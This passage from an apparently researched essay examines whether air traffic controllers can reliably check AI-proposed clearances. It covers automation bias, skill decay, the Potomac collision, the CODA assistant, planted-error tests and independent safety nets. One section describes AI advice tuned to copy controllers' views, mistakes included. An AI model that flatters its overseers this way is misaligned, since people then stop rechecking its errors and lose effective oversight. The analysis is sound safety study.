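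This second part would not need a very large sample. Suppose non-helpers catch 80% of unsafe proposals and helpers catch 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 200 unsafe proposals in each group. If each controller judged ten, the study would need 40 controllers, 20 in each group, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. MAHALO had 32 controllers. Building two tools would be the main expense, though Wizard-of-Oz prototypes could reduce the cost of a first attempt. The study would compare the two groups but would not predict how many errors they would catch in ordinary work.

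### Who takes part, and what they can change

Controllers who volunteer for a development project may not resemble those who will have to use the result. Most of the eight controllers Fennedy and colleagues recruited online were interested in AI and willing to learn more about it. Volunteers also learn how the tool works during the project. After a year of workshops, they know why it makes a certain odd turn, but a colleague who first sees that turn on shift does not.

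Developers can reduce this problem by inviting sceptics, drawing people from several watches and centres, and testing the tool with controllers who have never seen it. They should also give some of IFATCA's roles to different people, because a controller who wrote the requirements may be too attached to the tool to validate it. Controllers already teach each other the weaknesses of their tools, so those who took part can still pass on what they learned, though they could also spread unwarranted confidence this way.

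A harsher criticism is that managers may consult controllers mainly to win their consent. Bonelli says that controllers who do not trust a system will not use it. That is probably true, but a provider could take it as a reason to persuade controllers instead of improving the system. It could then hold a few workshops and call a tool "controller-approved" without changing anything.

Controllers' power to change or stop the tool matters more than the provider's motive for consulting them. If controllers conclude that the tool solves the wrong problem, the provider should be able to drop it. The provider should also record each request they make, with the reason for accepting or refusing it. Even a provider that consulted controllers only to win them over would have learned about HAIKU's missed arrows, and fixing that problem would have helped every user.

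### Advice shaped to please

If developers judge a tool by how much controllers like it, they may end up with one that repeats what controllers already think. This can make agreement between the controller and the tool much less reliable. Suppose a controller and an AI each judge whether a climb is safe, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are wrong about once in 360 cases. If the AI has instead learned to copy the controller, mistakes included, they are wrong once in 20 cases, the same as the controller working alone. All eight controllers in Fennedy's study said they would accept advice that matched their own view, so nobody would recheck those cases.

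Advice tailored to each controller could also cause problems when one takes over from another. If the first prefers to leave ten miles between aircraft and the second prefers six, the second inherits traffic spaced at ten miles while the tool starts giving advice based on six. Westin and colleagues raise this problem themselves, since controllers need to understand what a colleague was doing and why.

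They defend conformance as a starting point. Controllers may need to use a machine before they trust it, but may not use it until they trust it, so advice that matches their habits could persuade them to start. The system could then gradually move from those habits towards better solutions, and become something like a trainer.

The plan has a weakness: in the first stage, controllers learn to trust advice that resembles their own. If the system then changes gradually, they may extend that trust to solutions they have never learned to judge. A provider could avoid this by changing the advice in announced steps. Before each step, controllers would try the new kind of solution in a simulator, including cases where it goes wrong. The provider would check that they could still identify those cases before using the new solutions with real traffic.

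## Does a controller who checks an AI catch its errors?

Keeping a human in the loop improves safety only if that person stops errors. Controllers who can identify an AI's bad proposals in a test may still miss them at work, where bad proposals would be rare and controllers would also have other traffic to watch. Checking is a different task from controlling, and people may do it worse as the AI improves. Experiments partly support this concern, but they have not measured how many errors controllers would catch from an AI that is almost always right.

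### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about factories and power plants, observed that designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts that the designers cannot automate. People also have to notice when the automation fails and take over. They learn to do both by running the process themselves, and the automation takes that experience away.

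Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot follow each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

That is too pessimistic for many clearances, because a solution can be much easier to check than to find. An agent might compare hundreds of plans before proposing that IVB995, the invented flight, stop its climb at level 340. The controller only has to see that DJK0905 will cross at level 360 and that nothing else is in the way. It is much harder to check that a plan for eight aircraft stays safe if one climbs slowly. Bainbridge proposed that the computer use methods, and work at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if others would be more efficient. NATS's instructors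 prefer orderly manoeuvres for a similar reason.

### Attention, and the habit of accepting

Attention fades when little happens. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could watch effectively for rare signals for only about half an hour. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the head of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites a 1989 experiment in a simulated control room. After more than 90 minutes, participants took longer to detect complex events, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Controllers often work for an hour or two before a break, so this could happen in an ordinary session.

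Fading attention is most dangerous when the controller is on the loop, because nothing makes them look at any particular aircraft. A controller in the loop has a reason to look each time the AI proposes something, but can press "accept" without looking properly. Some industrial plants had operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

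Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues describe two forms of over-reliance. Complacency means checking a system too seldom, and so catching its errors late or not at all. Automation bias means using the system's suggestion instead of looking at the information. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot and instructor, told Scientific American that people lower their guard when they start depending on automation.

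This is partly an understandable response to experience. If each check takes ten seconds and one proposal in 1,000 is bad, a controller does nearly three hours of checking per bad proposal. If one in 10,000 is bad, that rises to nearly 28 hours. Almost all of those checks confirm that the AI was right, while other aircraft also need attention.

### Losing the picture, the time and the skill

Controllers make decisions from a mental picture of the traffic, which Homendy divides into perceiving the aircraft, understanding what they are doing, and predicting where they will go. A controller who plans a climb has to do all three, but one who approves a climb proposed by an AI may only see the aircraft on the display.

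Controllers need time to rebuild their mental picture of the traffic. Bainbridge reports that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a controller whose AI agent has just failed does not have 15 minutes. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues say that people who monitor automation are often slow to notice that they need to intervene, and then need more time to understand the situation.

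Even experts working without AI can be slow to notice something unusual. In a 2021 study that Homendy cites, experienced tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. In 204 seconds, the gap between two jets closing head-on at 16 miles a minute shrinks by 54 miles. Tower controllers watch for different events than area controllers do, so this comparison only indicates how much slow detection could matter.

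Checking also takes time from other work. If a controller receives 200 proposals during six hours at the display, checking each for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Controllers who check less to save time would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

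Skills decline more slowly. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. Bainbridge argues that someone who has monitored for a long time may become inexperienced again, yet would have to take over when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. For controllers, the equivalent skills are judging when to start a turn, remembering techniques for unusual conflicts and setting priorities quickly.

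This decline might stay hidden for years, because the first controllers to supervise an AI would have learned to control traffic without one. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A successful trial with today's controllers would therefore not show how well people trained alongside the AI would do 20 years later.

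### What happened when aids made mistakes

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified, experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots would share some decisions with controllers. The controllers had a tool for dealing with conflicts, which was reliable in the first experiment and inaccurate in the second.

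The reliable tool improved controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. With the inaccurate tool, they detected one particular conflict less well than with no tool. A result from a single conflict cannot establish what share of errors controllers catch, but it suggests that experience and full qualification are not enough to stop an inaccurate tool from worsening detection.

Detecting a conflict that a tool missed also differs from rejecting a bad clearance that it proposed. When a tool misses a conflict, nothing on the display may prompt the controller to look, whereas a bad proposal at least shows which aircraft to examine. Controllers might therefore catch bad proposals more often than missed conflicts, but they might also catch them less often, because a proposal implies that the problem already has a solution.

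The amount of automation probably matters too. A researcher named Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. According to General Aviation News (2009), those with more automation were less able to detect collisions after the automation failed. The participants lacked a controller's years of practice, so the size of the effect could be different in a control room.

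Her result fits a pattern described in slides published by NASA. The more work automation takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more trouble it causes when it fails. According to the slides, transparency can reduce the trouble by helping people understand the situation. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues are less confident, citing two experiments in which more transparency did not necessarily improve outcomes. A display that explains a proposal can help only if the controller has time to read it and still has a reason to doubt the proposal.

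There is also evidence that people can use imperfect advice well. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close, either alone or with advice that was right 90% of the time. The researchers concluded that such advice could improve accuracy while keeping misuse low. But this advice was wrong about 100 times in 1,000, so people would have good reason to keep checking it. They would have less reason to check an AI that was wrong once in 1,000 times.

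Recent research has not filled this gap. The MAHALO experiments on personalized and explained advice did not deliberately include unsafe proposals. A 2026 paper on CODA, a digital assistant for controllers, describes the assistant's design but does not measure whether controllers catch its errors.

### A better AI with the same result

An invented example shows why the gap matters. If an AI makes 200 proposals per shift and one in 1,000 is bad, the controller sees a bad one about every five shifts. If the controller catches 95% of the bad proposals, one in every 20,000 proposals is bad and gets through.

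The developers then improve the AI so that it makes a tenth as many bad proposals. The controller now sees a bad proposal only once in 50 shifts, has come to expect good ones, and catches only half of the bad ones.

| | Original AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average interval between them | 5 shifts | 50 shifts |
| Share the controller catches | 95% | 50% |
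| Bad proposals that get through | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The last row is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the controller misses. The error rate falls to a tenth of its original value, but the share missed rises from 5% to 50%, so the result is the same. A provider that used the improvement to justify doubling traffic without adding controllers would have twice as many bad clearances.

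This effect cannot cancel every improvement in the AI. If the AI made one bad proposal in 100,000, the system's error rate would still be lower than one in 20,000, even if the controller caught nothing. The controller's checks would then add little to safety.

A controller can also introduce errors by rejecting a good proposal and replacing it with an unsafe one. If the controller rejects 2% of good proposals and one in 1,000 of the replacements is unsafe, this adds 2 unsafe clearances per 100,000 proposals to the 5 that already get through. A full test of a controller working with an AI would have to count both kinds of error.

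Nobody has measured these quantities in live traffic for an AI that proposes clearances. Hawk, Project Bluebird's rule-based agent, failed to ensure separation six times in 90 minutes of its first exam, which gives a rough error rate for one prototype in simulation. The experiments support the claim that relying on automation can reduce error detection, but they don't establish the fall from 95% to 50%.

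Controllers' recovery from ordinary errors is only loosely comparable to catching an AI's errors. Homendy cites observations at two American centres in which 13% of errors led to an undesired state, meaning a reduced margin of safety. Controllers did not catch all of the other 87%, since some errors are harmless even if nobody notices them.

Measuring the catch rate under realistic conditions would take a lot of time. About 20 bad proposals would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 95% from one of 50%, since controllers would catch about 19 at the higher rate and 10 at the lower. At one bad proposal every 50 shifts, researchers would need 1,000 simulated shifts. Inserting errors more often would shorten the study, but it would also make controllers more alert, so the study would no longer measure how well they catch rare errors.

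### Twenty-six seconds over the Potomac

A controller who misses an AI's error may still get a warning from a safety net. The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, which did not involve AI, shows how little time that warning can leave. An Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

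One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, and there were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. The investigators' final report, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away. They reported it in sight and received approval to keep clear of it by eye. |
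| 26 | A conflict alert began in the tower. |
| 20 | The controller asked whether the crew had the jet in sight. The aircraft were about 1 nautical mile apart, closing at about 200 knots. |
| 17 | The controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a radio switch and blocked most of the instruction. |
| 15 | The helicopter's instructor pilot reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved separation by eye. |
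| 6 | The instructor asked the pilot to move left. |

The controller spoke six seconds after the alert began. He recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have drawn his attention to it. In his first transmission, he asked a question instead of giving an instruction.

According to Homendy, the controller should have sent both crews a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and telling them to climb, descend or turn. The investigators concluded that either crew could then have acted to avoid the collision. If the message had begun 20 seconds before impact and taken five seconds to say, and a pilot had needed five more to react, ten seconds would have remained. A steady climb at 1,500 feet a minute gains 250 feet in that time. Ten seconds was enough time for a well-practised response, but hardly enough to work one out. The investigators noted that asking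 whether the crew could see the jet took less thought than giving a full safety alert.

Wilson (2026), in the NTSB presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, says that conflict alerts were common at this tower and that controllers might have become desensitised to them. The alerts also looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. An alert for an imminent collision is less likely to stand out if a controller hears many identical ones that need no action.

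The controller was also relying on the helicopter crew's judgement. The crew had said they could see the jet, and separation by eye had worked repeatedly at this airport. The investigators think the controller probably expected it to work again, which made a deviation harder to notice. A controller who has accepted thousands of good proposals from an AI could come to rely on it in the same way.

Extra observers did not prevent the collision either. An assistant controller, whose duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down helicopter movements when she heard the alert. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a required break, and did not remember the alert. Investigators concluded that he was probably less alert by then. A second person watching an AI would therefore help only if that person had the time, rest and information to do it.

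Area controllers keep aircraft further apart than tower controllers do, so they may receive alerts earlier. But two jets closing at 16 miles a minute get about 7 miles closer in 26 seconds, which is more than the separation minimum, so a conflict alert is a poor substitute for catching a bad proposal several minutes earlier.

### Keeping controllers' hands on the traffic

Regular practice is the simplest remedy for loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. The UK's rule for sector validation is 14 hours a month, or about 53 minutes a shift over 16 shifts.

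The rule sets a minimum for people who control traffic as their ordinary job, so it doesn't show that 14 hours would be enough for people who spent the rest of their time supervising an AI. It would also do little good if providers could count hours spent approving proposals, because controllers could meet it without finding any solutions themselves. A regulator would need to specify how much of the time controllers must work unaided.

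The difficulty of the traffic matters as much as the hours of practice. Controllers cannot safely practise controlling traffic by hand at a level they can manage only with the AI. The provider could schedule practice for quiet periods, but that would not prepare anyone for an AI failure at a busy time. It could also reduce traffic for the practice session, but it would then give up some of the capacity that justified the AI.

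EUROCONTROL's ARGOS would handle simple flights and leave complex ones to controllers, who would therefore keep practising on difficult problems. But Bainbridge warned that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Simple flights still occupy airspace, and a controller who has not been following them may overlook one when solving a complex conflict.

Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between roles, having them continue hands-on control, and teaching them an agent's methods and limits. The proposals are sensible, but the researchers did not test them. Hands-on practice would also do little to keep controllers attentive during the hours when they were only checking the AI.

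### Rehearsing failures

Simulators can give controllers experience of failures that are too rare or dangerous to learn from at work. Bainbridge recommends frequent practice on a realistic simulator when people have to respond quickly. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so she also wants training to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. For example, controllers might practise recognising that an agent is using false aircraft positions, even if they don't know which sensor has failed.

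After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended annual scenario-based training in spotting threats and correcting errors, known as "threat and error management". The FAA had told the board that it delivered such training in 2017 and that future controllers would receive it, but none of the controllers involved in the accident knew the term. The NTSB reasons that practice makes responses more automatic and leaves more attention for the situation. The research it cites supports this in general, but a provider would still have to test whether training helped controllers catch an AI's errors months later.

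A provider could also plant errors among the AI's real proposals and count how many the controllers caught. A separate program would stop the planted errors from reaching an aircraft. With one planted error per shift, controllers would see 50 of them for every real error from the improved AI. But a controller who accepted a planted error would be wrong about what the aircraft was going to do, so the system would have to correct the controller immediately.

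Bainbridge opposed artificially increasing a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Telling controllers afterwards which errors were planted might reduce that problem, since they could then judge the AI on its real record. But they might get better at catching only the kinds of error that the designers thought to plant. Testing this in a simulator would be safer than starting with real traffic.

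### Sharing tasks as workload changes

Another approach, taken by the European project CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), is to give software only minor tasks and adjust its role as the controller gets busier. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In Manual, the assistant monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it starts the task, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto it.

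CODA may help with tasks such as changing an aircraft's transponder code or preparing to pass it to another sector, but it is never allowed to take over conflict detection or resolution. Whether it may suggest a direct route therefore depends on the route's purpose. CODA may suggest one to shorten a flight if the route is free of conflicts, but using a direct route to solve a conflict remains the controller's decision.

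To choose a mode, CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), both now and in the near future. Estimates of mental state can draw on signals such as heart activity, eye movements and brain activity. For each measure, it calculates:

score = (weight of now × present rating) + (weight of prediction × predicted rating)

The two weights add up to 1, so with equal weights, traffic that is medium now and high soon scores 2.5. CODA compares the highest of the three scores with a threshold. If the threshold for Proactive-Light were 2.25, CODA would switch from Manual to Proactive-Light once the score had stayed above 2.25 for a set time. It would switch back only at a lower score, such as 1.75, so that small changes in the score did not make it alternate between modes. It cannot enter Proactive-Strong without a sufficiently reliable estimate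 of the controller's mental state.

This design avoids much of the checking problem because controllers keep solving conflicts, and so keep practising the skills they would need. It does not show how to make controllers better at checking an AI's clearances. If designers applied the same scheme to clearances, the AI would take the most initiative when the controller was busiest and least able to check its work.

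The scheme handles boredom less well. Veyrié and colleagues write that poor mental readiness can support more automation if traffic or task load is also high. But their formula uses the highest of the three scores, so a drowsy controller with little traffic could also trigger more automation. Losing tasks could then make it even harder for that controller to stay awake.

Workshops with experienced controllers shaped these rules. The paper does not report any measured improvement in safety or performance, and a separate publication reports preliminary trials. CODA is a promising way to keep controllers involved, but its practical benefit is still unproven.

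### Safety nets that do not share the same mistake

Some failures happen too fast for a person to respond. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a process without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Collision-avoidance equipment already serves this purpose in aircraft.

Better equipment could have given the jet's crew more warning near Washington, without relying on the controller to notice anything. The jet's system announced nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb or descend. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, a more capable system could have first alerted the crew 59 seconds before the collision.

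Safety nets add the most protection when they fail for different reasons from the AI and the controller. In the invented example, one clearance in 20,000 is bad and gets past the controller. An independent safety net that catches 90% of these would reduce the rate to one in 200,000. But if half of them come from false position data that the safety net also uses, it catches none of that half and 90% of the rest, which reduces the rate to only about one in 36,000.

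A provider could reduce this overlap by using separate position data, or by having a program written by a different team check each proposal before the controller sees it. Checking this early would leave more time than a conflict alert, but it would produce false alarms. Developers would have to keep false alarms rare enough that controllers did not learn to dismiss the warnings.
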